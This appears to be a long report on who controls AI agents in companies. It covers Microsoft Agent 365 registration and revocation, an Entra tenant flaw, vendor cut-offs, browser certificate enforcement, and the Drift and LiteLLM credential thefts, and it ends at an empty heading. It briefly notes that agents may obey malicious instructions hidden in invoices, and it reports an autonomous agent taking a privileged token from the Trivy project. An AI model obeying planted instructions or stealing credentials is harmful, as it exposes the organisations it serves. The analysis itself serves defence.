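SAP can control only what agents do in SAP's own systems. Microsoft designed Agent 365 to oversee a company's agents wherever they run, including agents built with SAP's software. Agent 365 relies on Entra, the Microsoft service many companies already use to sign in employees. Agents now get identities in Entra too, so administrators can apply rules to them much as they do to employees.

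### From registration to revocation

Suppose the sales team at the invoice company builds an agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. The agent uses Salesforce records to answer customers' questions about their bills, and looks up signed delivery notes in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

Registration starts with linking the two platforms and doesn't require changing the agent's code. In the preview that Microsoft documented, a Salesforce administrator creates a credential that lets Agent 365 manage user data and make requests at any time. A Microsoft 365 administrator enters this credential and starts a sync, which copies details of the company's Salesforce agents into the registry. In November 2026, Microsoft added a guided set-up and, for some platforms, a way to connect without storing a credential (Microsoft, 2026).

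The billing agent then gets an Entra Agent ID, which is separate from any employee's identity, so an administrator can restrict the agent without locking out the person who uses it. The company can also name a sponsor, an employee responsible for the agent's access.

*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes templates that bundle a company's existing security rules, which an administrator can apply when approving an agent. One rule might let the billing agent read delivery notes but no other documents, and another might stop it from emailing confidential files to outsiders. Entra checks the agent's identity and current risk before granting access. *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) points out that when Microsoft's Copilot changes a Salesforce record, Salesforce still decides, under its own rules, which actions the user may take.

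Once the agent is running, the registry shows its owner, its tools and the platform it came from. For some platforms it also shows what people asked the agent, what it did and whether it succeeded. eGroup's *What Microsoft Agent 365 Actually Does For Custom Agents (Claude)* found that registration and activity reporting are separate, and that if customers can use a web chat without signing in, the log can't show who made a request. An agent can therefore be in the registry while administrators know little about its work.

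Microsoft's security products also check for signs of trouble, such as unusual access to data, and use them to continuously update each agent's risk level. This feature was in preview in November. If the billing agent suddenly downloaded thousands of delivery notes, its risk level could rise and Entra could cut its access automatically. Some of these controls require Microsoft's E7 package, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), so smaller organisations may have to do without them.

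Cutting off agents automatically requires very accurate scores. Suppose a company has 150,000 agents, 150 of them compromised, and the scoring system flags 90 per cent of the compromised agents and 1 per cent of the healthy ones. It would flag 135 compromised agents and about 1,500 healthy ones, so only about one flagged agent in twelve would be compromised. These error rates are invented, but they show why a company might limit a flagged agent first and let a person decide whether to stop it.

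An administrator can revoke the billing agent's Entra identity. It should then lose access to SharePoint, but it could probably still answer customers from records in Salesforce, because Salesforce grants that access itself. To stop the agent completely, someone would have to turn it off in Salesforce.

### Seeing, limiting and stopping

What an administrator can do depends on where the agent runs:

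| Where the agent runs | See it | Limit it | Stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Detailed registry entry | Microsoft's identity, data and security rules | Block it across Microsoft's products |
| Microsoft Foundry | Automatic entry once published | Mostly the same rules | A registry block affects only Copilot Chat |
| A connected outside platform | Detail varies by platform | Rules on resources that Entra protects | Revoke its Entra identity; other actions only if the platform offers them |
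| A managed Windows computer | If Microsoft's tools recognise it | Rules on its tools and network traffic | Block the program from running |
| An unconnected platform | No | Only where it needs access through Entra | No |

Foundry is Microsoft's own platform for developers, yet Microsoft warns that blocking a Foundry agent in the admin centre affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. If a customer had also built the agent into its website, that version could keep running. An administrator who saw "blocked" in the registry might wrongly assume that the agent no longer posed a risk.

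Disabling the agent's identity goes further. Entra creates agent identities from templates called blueprints. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft products, describes disabling a blueprint as a "kill switch" in *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365*. Deleting a blueprint also deletes the identities of all agents made from it, so Rencore advises customers to disable the blueprint before deleting it if anyone might still be using it.

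Deletion is a poor emergency stop because it is permanent. When an administrator deletes an agent made with Microsoft's Agent Builder, this also deletes associated files that investigators may need. Yet deletion was the first action Agent 365 offered for agents on other companies' platforms, with starting and stopping planned for later. The AI Agent Index found similarly blunt stop controls on some business platforms.

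### What 50 million registrations measure

Organisations registered more than 50 million agents between the launch in May 2026 and November 17, by Microsoft's count, or about 250,000 a day on average. Microsoft is extending Entra identities to agents from Salesforce Agentforce, Amazon AgentCore, Google Vertex AI, Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath, and expects to finish in December.

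The count does not measure Microsoft's market share, partly because many agents enter the registry without anyone choosing Agent 365 for them. According to Microsoft, any agent a subscriber publishes in Foundry appears in the registry automatically. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that Copilot Studio gives every new agent an Entra identity and that customers can't opt out. The count also doesn't reflect how much work each agent does, so a company that builds 1,000 agents and forgets most of them adds 1,000 times as much to the total as a company whose only agent pays every supplier.

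Several vendors can also count the same agent. The billing agent runs on Salesforce's platform, may use another company's model, and is registered with Microsoft, so all three companies could reasonably count it.

Gartner's October 2026 review of agent-management platforms named Microsoft a "Leader" (Abdo and Smith, 2026, *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner Magic Quadrant*). The review compares vendors' products and prospects, so this placement doesn't measure market share either. *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant* (Quickenden, 2026) reproduces Gartner's criticism that Agent 365 gives fuller identity, monitoring and policy controls for Microsoft's own agents, and for those whose developers used its software kit, than for other agents. Microsoft may have ordinary technical reasons for this, but it also sells agents that compete with the ones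 it oversees. The test of equal treatment for competitors' agents therefore applies to Microsoft as well as to SAP.

Gartner also warned about lock-in. All the main advantages of Agent 365 depend on other Microsoft products, and customers need the E5 office package or an equivalent before they can buy it. Agent 365 alone costs $15 a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, which comes to $180,000 a year for 1,000 people. For a company that already pays for the other products, adding Agent 365 may be much cheaper than assembling a rival system.

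Companies seem to need some kind of registry. Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by the end of 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, and that agent-management platforms will handle 60 per cent of all agents by 2029. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but if the second is right, 40 per cent of agents will still be outside any such platform.

### Agents outside the registry

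Some agents don't appear in Agent 365 because nobody has connected them. A marketing team might pay for an agent on a small vendor's website and upload a customer list by hand. The agent never sends Entra an access request, so Agent 365 has nothing to check. Employees are probably more likely to do this when official approval is slow, and Quickenden warns that locking everything down can push people towards unapproved tools.

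Agents on employees' own machines can read files and run programs without going through any cloud platform. At launch, Agent 365 could find only one local agent, OpenClaw, and only on Windows devices, with Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI to follow. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) reports that the admin centre covered 40 local agents by late November. A new or home-made agent may still not be on the list.

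Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* explains that Microsoft's device-management software blocks a local agent by stopping its program from running on Windows computers that a company manages. The block does not apply if an employee copies invoices to a personal laptop and runs an agent there. The company may have a record of the download, but not of what the agent did with the files.

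Agent 365 may also have only partial control over agents on connected platforms, because it can perform only the actions that a platform makes available to outside software. If a platform lets Microsoft list its agents but not pause them, an administrator who sees a problem with an agent must sign in to that platform to pause it. The platform's owner therefore keeps some control over the agents, much as SAP does over its records.

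### A flaw in the shared identity service

Entra keeps each organisation's users and settings in a separate tenant, so that one customer can't enter another's systems. On July 14, 2025, the Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema told Microsoft about a flaw that broke this separation. Mollema writes in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have acted as an administrator in any tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's official record, rates its severity 10 out of 10.

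An administrator can read staff details, change security policies and create new accounts, and can extend that access to the organisation's email and documents. No setting could have protected a customer from the flaw. Mollema tested it only in his own tenants. An attacker could have read the directory without leaving a trace, though any changes would usually have been logged as if a legitimate administrator had made them.

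Microsoft released a worldwide fix on July 17, three days after the report, and added further restrictions on August 6. It published a notice in September and told The Stack that it had found no evidence of abuse. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because customers had no logs that would show silent reading. The notice correctly said that customers did not have to do anything, but SecurityWeek argues that it disguised how serious the threat had been.

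The flaw predates the sale of Agent 365 and did not involve agents. A similar flaw today could do more damage, because an intruder with an administrator's powers could remove the limits on a company's agents or register a malicious one. Connections to other platforms could spread the damage. In the preview, the credential for Amazon's platform allowed running and deleting agents there, and the one for Google's allowed deleting them. Connecting without a stored credential leaves no key to steal, but the other platform still has to trust Entra.

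The fast repair was also a result of concentration. Microsoft ran the faulty service, so it could protect every customer at once, whereas the fix for MCP's software kits depended on each developer. But the shared service also gave one attacker a possible route to every customer before Mollema found the flaw. A hub can also fail without an attacker, as happened with the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024.

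### Who can use the off switch

In normal use, the customer's administrators decide whether to block an agent, revoke its identity or disconnect a whole platform. Some customers share this power with an outside firm, and in November Microsoft previewed a tool that lets such a firm manage agents for all its clients from one place. This could help small organisations without security staff, but a mistake or break-in at the firm could affect all its clients.

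Microsoft can also withdraw its services, and it has withdrawn some from part of a government. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25, its president told employees that the company had disabled certain services to a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

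Smith said that Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report. The review used Microsoft's own financial records and messages and did not look at the customer's content. Smith added that the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel.

This case shows that a vendor can enforce its rules even against a powerful customer, but Microsoft did not act until 50 days after the article. It also depended partly on outsiders, since Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The same conflict would arise with agents, because if Microsoft promises not to read what a customer's agents do, it will often be unable to tell that they are doing something harmful.

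Withdrawing service may also move the activity elsewhere. The Guardian's sources said the unit had transferred its data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to GeekWire. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to The Guardian. A cut-off is more likely to end an activity when the customer has few alternatives, but having few alternatives also makes a mistaken or abusive cut-off more harmful.

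A government might get Microsoft to use the switch. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, including its prosecutor, Karim Khan, who reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Krytyka Polityczna's *At America's mercy. What if Trump ordered us to turn off Gmail?* (2026) reports that Microsoft denied cutting off the account and said the court was responsible. But Dutch newspapers reported in early 2026 that Microsoft had told the court what to do, and that email for the whole organisation might otherwise have been at risk. If that is right, the threat of losing email was enough to make the court act, and Microsoft did not have to cut off the account itself.

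The United States imposed full sanctions on the court on October 9, 2026, and gave it and its supporters what *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls a six-month ultimatum. *‘Piece by piece’* (Quell, 2026) reports that American businesses have the same six months to end their ties with the court. Technology companies seem to be exempt. A Treasury licence from the same day lets them keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, with no stated end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state agency's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. So the sanctions have not clearly cut the court off from Microsoft, but the court's access now depends on a licence from the government that is trying to stop its work.

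Buying from several vendors doesn't remove this risk if they all answer to the same government. A European company could use Microsoft for identity, Amazon for hosting and Salesforce for its agents, and American sanctions could still affect all three. The concentration index would not show this shared dependence.

Microsoft has responded to such fears in Europe. It is introducing oversight by EU partners when its engineers access customers' systems, and now offers versions of Foundry and GitHub that run on customers' own hardware, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). These measures address spying and some of the dependence on Microsoft's cloud. But Gartner describes Agent 365 as a public cloud service, so a company that runs its models on its own hardware could still need Microsoft's cloud to manage its agents.

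Hinchcliffe recommends that a company test whether it can move its policies, evaluations and records of past actions to another system and keep operating. The invoice company could try this by switching its billing agent to a different identity service for a day and checking whether the agent still finds delivery notes, obeys the same limits and leaves a usable log.

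## How browser makers enforce security rules on website certificates

When someone opens a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, which is its proof of identity. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide whose certificates to accept, and browser makers had this off switch long before Microsoft had one for agents. They have used it to make hundreds of other organisations improve their security, which is the strongest historical evidence that a concentrated layer can make its users safer.

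### Certificate authorities and root programmes

A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser checks that the chain of signatures from the certificate leads to a root authority on a list that came with the browser or the operating system. If it doesn't, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

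Suppose an employee of the invoice company signs in to Business Central from a hotel. An attacker who controls the hotel's network and has a forged certificate for Microsoft's sign-in page could pose as Microsoft and collect the password. Microsoft can't prevent this by choosing its authority carefully, because browsers usually let any authority on the list vouch for any website, as Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* There are hundreds of root authorities, so every site's security depends on the weakest of them, and only whoever controls the list can do much to reduce that risk.

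Each of the four browser makers runs a root programme, which sets the conditions for joining and staying on its list of trusted certificate authorities. Authorities have to pass yearly audits and follow the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers both vote. If a browser maker drops an authority, websites can't use that authority's new certificates to reach the browser's users, so few will buy them.

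### DigiNotar in 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation for the government, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first forged certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the forgeries it knew about, but it missed one for Google's sites. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

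The forgery became public on August 28, and Mozilla removed DigiNotar within five days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that it did so because DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them. Investigators eventually identified 531, but the intruder had tampered with the logs, so there may have been more. Microsoft, Google and Apple also released updates, according to CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011).

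At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government sites, but it withdrew the exemption after the government audited DigiNotar and changed its mind. After Mozilla's first fix, Firefox could still accept DigiNotar's certificates if another authority had vouched for DigiNotar. An update on September 6, described in Mozilla's *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011), made Firefox reject them explicitly. Mozilla completed the removal nine days after the forgery was published.

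Websites had almost no time to prepare. The Dutch government said it could not guarantee the security of its own sites and in effect told citizens to go back to pen and paper, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy the same month.

Comodo, another authority, had also issued forged certificates after a break-in that March, but it kept its place on the lists. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately. Keeping Comodo gave other authorities a good reason to report break-ins, although Comodo was also a much larger company and would have been harder to remove.

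### Symantec in 2017 and 2018

Symantec sold certificates under several brands, including VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte. In 2015 it admitted issuing test certificates for websites it did not control, including Google's. *Quantifying Untrusted Symantec Certificates* (2018) puts the number at about 2,600. Google then required Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs.

In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla discussion group reported further suspicious certificates. Google investigated and concluded that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. The number of certificates in question grew from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called Google's criticism "exaggerated and misleading" and said Google was singling it out (Redmondmag, 2017).

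Google could not reject all of Symantec's certificates at once, as Mozilla had done with DigiNotar's, because that would have blocked a large part of the web and taught people to ignore warnings. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the certificates valid in January 2015, and its certificates accounted for 42 per cent of all certificate checks in Firefox's data. Google thought the 42 per cent figure overstated the likely damage, because busy sites replace certificates easily.

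The browser makers agreed on a gradual plan instead, which Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, which was to issue certificates from new systems by December 2017. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's oldest certificates in April 2018 and began rejecting the rest that October, 21 months after the post that started the investigation.

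Even that schedule was too fast for some websites. Although DigiCert offered free replacements, well over 1 per cent of the top million sites, or more than 10,000, still had Symantec certificates that Firefox was about to reject. Mozilla announced that it would postpone the last step in rejecting them until later in the year (*Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*). Chrome went ahead in stages, starting with a small percentage of users (Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*).

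### Entrust in 2024

On June 27, 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve at Entrust. The case did not involve a break-in. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) mentions very late revocations in particular, though Sectigo is a rival that was inviting Entrust's customers to contact it. Google's policy requires an authority's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of keeping it, and Google decided that Entrust no longer met this standard.

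Chrome rejected only certificates that Entrust issued after November 11, 2024, about four and a half months after the announcement. Apple's and Mozilla's cut-offs fell later that month. Websites could keep their existing certificates until they expired and then buy new ones elsewhere. Companies that used Entrust certificates internally could override Chrome's decision on their own machines.

This disrupted websites much less than the earlier removals, but it left users exposed for longer. Certificates could last up to 398 days, so one that Entrust issued just before the cut-off could work until December 2025. That was acceptable because Google doubted Entrust's competence but had not found attackers using forged certificates. The same approach would have been a poor response to DigiNotar, where attackers were using them.

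### A public log of certificates

An issue-date cut-off works only if the authority can't backdate its certificates. Chrome gets the date from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that engineers began to standardise after the DigiNotar attack.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority usually sends a copy to several logs. Each log returns a signed, timestamped receipt that commits its operator to publishing the certificate, typically within 24 hours. The authority puts the receipts into the final certificate, and the browser checks them. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, with at least two companies running the logs.

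The logs are structured so that anyone can verify that old entries haven't been altered or deleted. If an authority issued a certificate for the invoice company's website without the company's knowledge, a monitoring service could find the entry and alert the company. Symantec's test certificate for google.com appeared in one of these logs. The logs make a bad certificate hard to hide, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

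A dishonest log could still issue a receipt and never publish the certificate. Browsers don't look up each certificate in the log, partly because that would reveal which sites a person visits. Chrome instead checks a random sample of certificates from users who have agreed to it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) analyses the system mathematically and finds that the basic version can identify the culprits only if the logs are honest. Chrome's sampling removes the need for that assumption, but Firefox and Safari don't do it.

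Certificate authorities did little to log the certificates they issued until browser makers forced them to. Google announced in September 2013 that it would require logging for a premium type of certificate from January 2015, and most authorities waited until the month before the deadline to comply. Google extended the rule to Symantec in 2016 and to all certificates issued after April 30, 2018.

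In February 2018, 63 per cent of Chrome's secure connections already met its standard for logging certificates, according to Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Chrome's rules were only partly responsible. About 42 per cent of the popular sites that complied had certificates from Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites and logged every certificate it obtained for customers. That September, 99.5 per cent of the connections that had to comply did so. By 2024, Chrome and Safari, which together had more than 90 per cent of the browser market, accepted only logged certificates (*How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, 2024). Treitz reports that all major browsers now support the system.

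### Shorter lifetimes

Browser makers have also pushed authorities to issue certificates that expire sooner, which limits how long a forged certificate is useful and speeds up removals. In 2020 authorities refused to shorten lifetimes voluntarily, so Apple imposed a limit of 398 days (Ristić, *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, 2025). The CA/Browser Forum approved the next reduction in April 2025, with 25 authorities in favour, none against and 5, including Entrust, abstaining (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). All four browser makers voted yes.

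The maximum lifetime of a certificate fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (*47 day certificates*). Under the 47-day limit, Entrust's last accepted certificates would have expired by the end of December 2024 instead of a year later. Even an authority as large as Symantec would be easier to remove, because its customers would have to replace their certificates within weeks anyway. But websites will need about eight certificates a year, so a long outage at a large authority would leave many of them without a valid one.

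### Why authorities complied

Much of the enforcement is automatic. If a certificate has too few log receipts, Chrome refuses the connection, and the certificate authority has nothing to negotiate. But software did not find Symantec's poor oversight of its partners, which came to light through audits and persistent questions from outsiders.

Browser makers also don't depend on certificate authorities for revenue, so they could remove one without losing much income. Google did have some stake in the outcome, though. One user in sahsanu's forum thread on the Symantec proposal asked, half in jest, whether Google was acting because it had started its own authority. The final plan also exempted a few independently run authorities under Symantec's roots. A participant in Google's discussion took these to be Apple's and Google's. The exemption may have had good technical reasons, since these authorities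 had separate audits.

DigiNotar's bankruptcy made the threat of removal credible. Days after removing DigiNotar, Mozilla told 54 other authorities to check their systems for intruders and report back by September 16. The threat was also credible because a website that leaves one authority can get an equivalent certificate from another without its visitors noticing.

Finally, Google and Mozilla argued their cases in public. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists Symantec's failures and the company's response to each. Mozilla concluded that one failure was not particularly severe, and that it could not fairly punish Symantec for some old audit findings because Mozilla had not objected at the time. Google moved its first deadline from August 2017 to April 2018 after months of debate. Microsoft and Apple were less open, and according to Google they did not announce such changes in advance.

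The evidence that these measures worked is that certificate authorities changed their behaviour and outsiders can now find certificates they previously could not see. Both changes improve safety, although no one can count the attacks that the measures prevented. Hundreds of authorities would probably not have made these changes without pressure from a few browser makers.

### Objections to the browser makers' power

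A reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement complained that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that innocent websites would suffer. A Mozilla employee replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The point about DigiNotar is reasonable, but switching browsers is a weaker remedy now that two browsers have most of the market, and it never helped website owners, who can't choose their visitors' browsers.

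Website owners made similar complaints about the Symantec plan. One called it vindictive and argued that Google could have made Symantec redo its checks without harming customers. The browser makers partly adopted this approach by having DigiCert take over and replace certificates. But some harm to customers was unavoidable, because if browser makers removed an authority only when no customer would suffer, they could never remove a large one.

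Concentration among browser makers strengthened enforcement, but Symantec's size as a certificate authority slowed it. The best arrangement for enforcement was few enforcers and many replaceable suppliers.

Browser makers also need each other's cooperation, because one that enforces a rule alone may lose users without protecting them. In July 2018, Chrome users clicked through 48 per cent of warnings about missing log receipts, compared with 28 per cent of all certificate warnings they could bypass. Other users switched to a browser that showed no warning.

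### What an agent platform could copy

An agent platform could automatically check whether an agent has its own identity, whether its access token names the right server and whether a connector's code matches the published version. It could refuse any agent or connector that failed. But no such check can show whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. Platforms could therefore enforce rules on identity and permissions about as firmly as Chrome enforces certificate logging, but rules on behaviour would depend on tests whose results suppliers could dispute.

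Platforms could also require developers to record each version of a public connector in a shared log. Microsoft could then spot a connector that falsely claimed to be its own, and customers could see when a connector had changed. The log would have to leave out the calls made through connectors, because they would reveal customers' business. It also would not cover connectors that companies build for their own use.

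Most large platforms would not be independent of the suppliers they judge, because they sell competing agents. A security company that sells no agents would be closer to the browser makers' position.

A threat of removal would be credible against most of the thousands of small connector developers, since customers could often find a substitute. It would be much less credible against the main connector to a company's accounts, because there may be no equivalent product and blocking it would stop the customer's work. Platforms also have no established counterpart to the CA/Browser Forum's common rules, so an agent that one platform refuses could move to another.

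Nothing technical prevents platforms from arguing their decisions in public. They could publish each refusal with the supplier's reply, as Mozilla did, and leave out confidential customer data. SAP's policy falls well short of this and has no appeal procedure.

Browser makers also don't need to hold websites' private keys or carry their traffic, an advantage that a gateway can't easily copy. If Google's update service failed, Chrome would keep using its last list of logs, and after 70 days without a new list it would stop requiring log receipts rather than block every site. A gateway carries each call and often holds customers' access tokens, so an outage or break-in can harm those customers immediately.

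## Credential thefts through Drift and LiteLLM

Connectors and gateways store credentials so that employees don't have to sign in at every step, and a thief who copies those credentials can often use them too. In August 2025, attackers used stolen access tokens from Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to more than 100 AI models, and the code collected credentials from machines that installed it. The companies that ran the services could cancel Drift's tokens for all customers at once, but LiteLLM's users had to find the malicious code and replace their credentials themselves.

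### Drift and Gainsight

Salesloft's Drift runs the chat window on many corporate websites. It needs access to the customer's Salesforce account to look up and record sales information. An administrator approves this once, and Drift then keeps a token to present to Salesforce whenever it needs access. A copy of the token is as valid as the original, so the thieves needed neither a password nor a flaw in Salesforce.

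The thefts lasted from August 8 until at least August 18, according to Google's report on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported customer accounts, user details and support cases in bulk, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. A token for one application could therefore lead to break-ins at several others.

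Google's report does not give the number of companies that lost data. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations in Massive Salesforce Data* reports that the attacks affected up to 700 Salesloft customers.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, including the refresh tokens that a program uses to get new access tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. Revoking the tokens protected every customer at once, even those that had not heard about the attack. But it came 12 days after the thefts began and two days after the last one Google reported, so it probably prevented further thefts rather than interrupting one.

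Salesloft's August 20 alert asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Until Google published its warning on August 26, a customer that had read only Salesloft's alert had little reason to search its own records for exposed passwords and change them.

The revocation also covered only Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email product and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Each platform directly controls only the tokens it issues, so several companies had to act to cut off all of the attackers' access.

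A similar incident in November 2025 involved Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their existing customers. Salesforce noticed unusual activity through Gainsight's applications, revoked their tokens for all customers and removed them from its marketplace. Removing Symantec from browsers took 21 months because so many websites depended on its certificates. Salesforce could act much faster against Drift and Gainsight, partly because most customers could manage for a while without a chat agent or a customer-tracking tool.

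### How malicious code reached LiteLLM

A company can run LiteLLM as its own gateway or include it as a library in another program. Either way, LiteLLM usually has access to the company's keys for several AI providers. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing product, puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that distributes LiteLLM, counts a roughly consistent 15 to 20 million installations a week. As with MCP's software kits, many of these are repeat installations by automated systems.

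The attack began with a different product. Trivy is a free tool from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws, and LiteLLM's developers ran it automatically as part of their build process. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, and LiteLLM's own reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | An autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw takes a privileged access token from the Trivy project |
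| March 1 | Aqua Security replaces its credentials, but some of the old access survives |
| March 19 | TeamPCP uses the surviving access to publish malicious versions of Trivy |
| March 24, 10:39 UTC | The first malicious LiteLLM release appears on PyPI |
| March 24, 10:52 UTC | A second malicious release follows |
| March 24, by 16:00 UTC | PyPI and LiteLLM's developers have deleted both releases |
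| March 30 | LiteLLM's developers announce a new, clean release |

In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's founders describe three weaknesses that let the attack spread from Trivy to their product. Their build system installed the newest version of Trivy instead of one they had checked. All the build steps ran in a shared environment. That environment also contained the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so a malicious version of Trivy could read them. The attackers then uploaded their releases directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a company that reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

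Engineers discovered the malicious code quickly, partly by luck. A mistake in the code made it start so many processes that machines crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Without that mistake, the code might have collected credentials for days or weeks. The official advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), credits Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch with reporting the malicious code.

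Accounts differ on how long the malicious releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, and many later articles repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads of those releases. PyPI's time is more plausible. LiteLLM averaged about 1,700 installations a minute, which would give only 68,000 installations of any version in 40 minutes. PyPI also ran the quarantine and says the first user report arrived 79 minutes after the upload.

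### What the estimate of 2,500 organisations counts

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK said the incident might have affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. These pipelines automatically test, build and publish a company's software, and they often hold powerful credentials. News reports wrongly attributed all of this to LiteLLM.

CloudSEK obtained files that it believes the attackers had captured, and worked out from their contents which organisations' systems they came from. The Hacker News (2026) describes the 434,000 as the approximate number of captured files, so the number of separate pipelines may be much lower. CloudSEK calls the totals "reconstructed exposure" and warns against reading them as proof that every listed organisation was compromised (SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*).

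Most of the exposure also came before the malicious LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records from the dataset, each for one organisation, and found that 2,085, or 95 per cent, showed data being collected before March 24. The earliest dated from 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. SecurityWeek therefore ran a second article two days after its first, headlined "Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise".

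That leaves 103 organisations that first appear on March 24, but the number of organisations that lost credentials through LiteLLM is unknown. Some of the 103 may have lost data through Trivy that day. An organisation that Trivy exposed on March 20 could also have installed the malicious LiteLLM four days later, and it would still count among the 95 per cent. The dataset consists mainly of pipeline files, so it probably misses many laptops and servers.

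The records also vary in quality. SOCRadar reports high confidence in the identification of 56 per cent of the organisations. Volkswagen's entry has 2,242 pipeline runs but no exposed secrets. Another entry has 3,459 secrets from only six files, which could be one long list of settings. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, treats the same dataset as a list of victims, which goes further than CloudSEK's description. Kurmi's employer, StepSecurity, sells protection against this kind of attack.

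Some of the harm is well documented. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. SecurityWeek (2026) reported in April that the LiteLLM attack had hit Mercor, an AI recruiting company, and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data.

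### Who could cancel the stolen credentials

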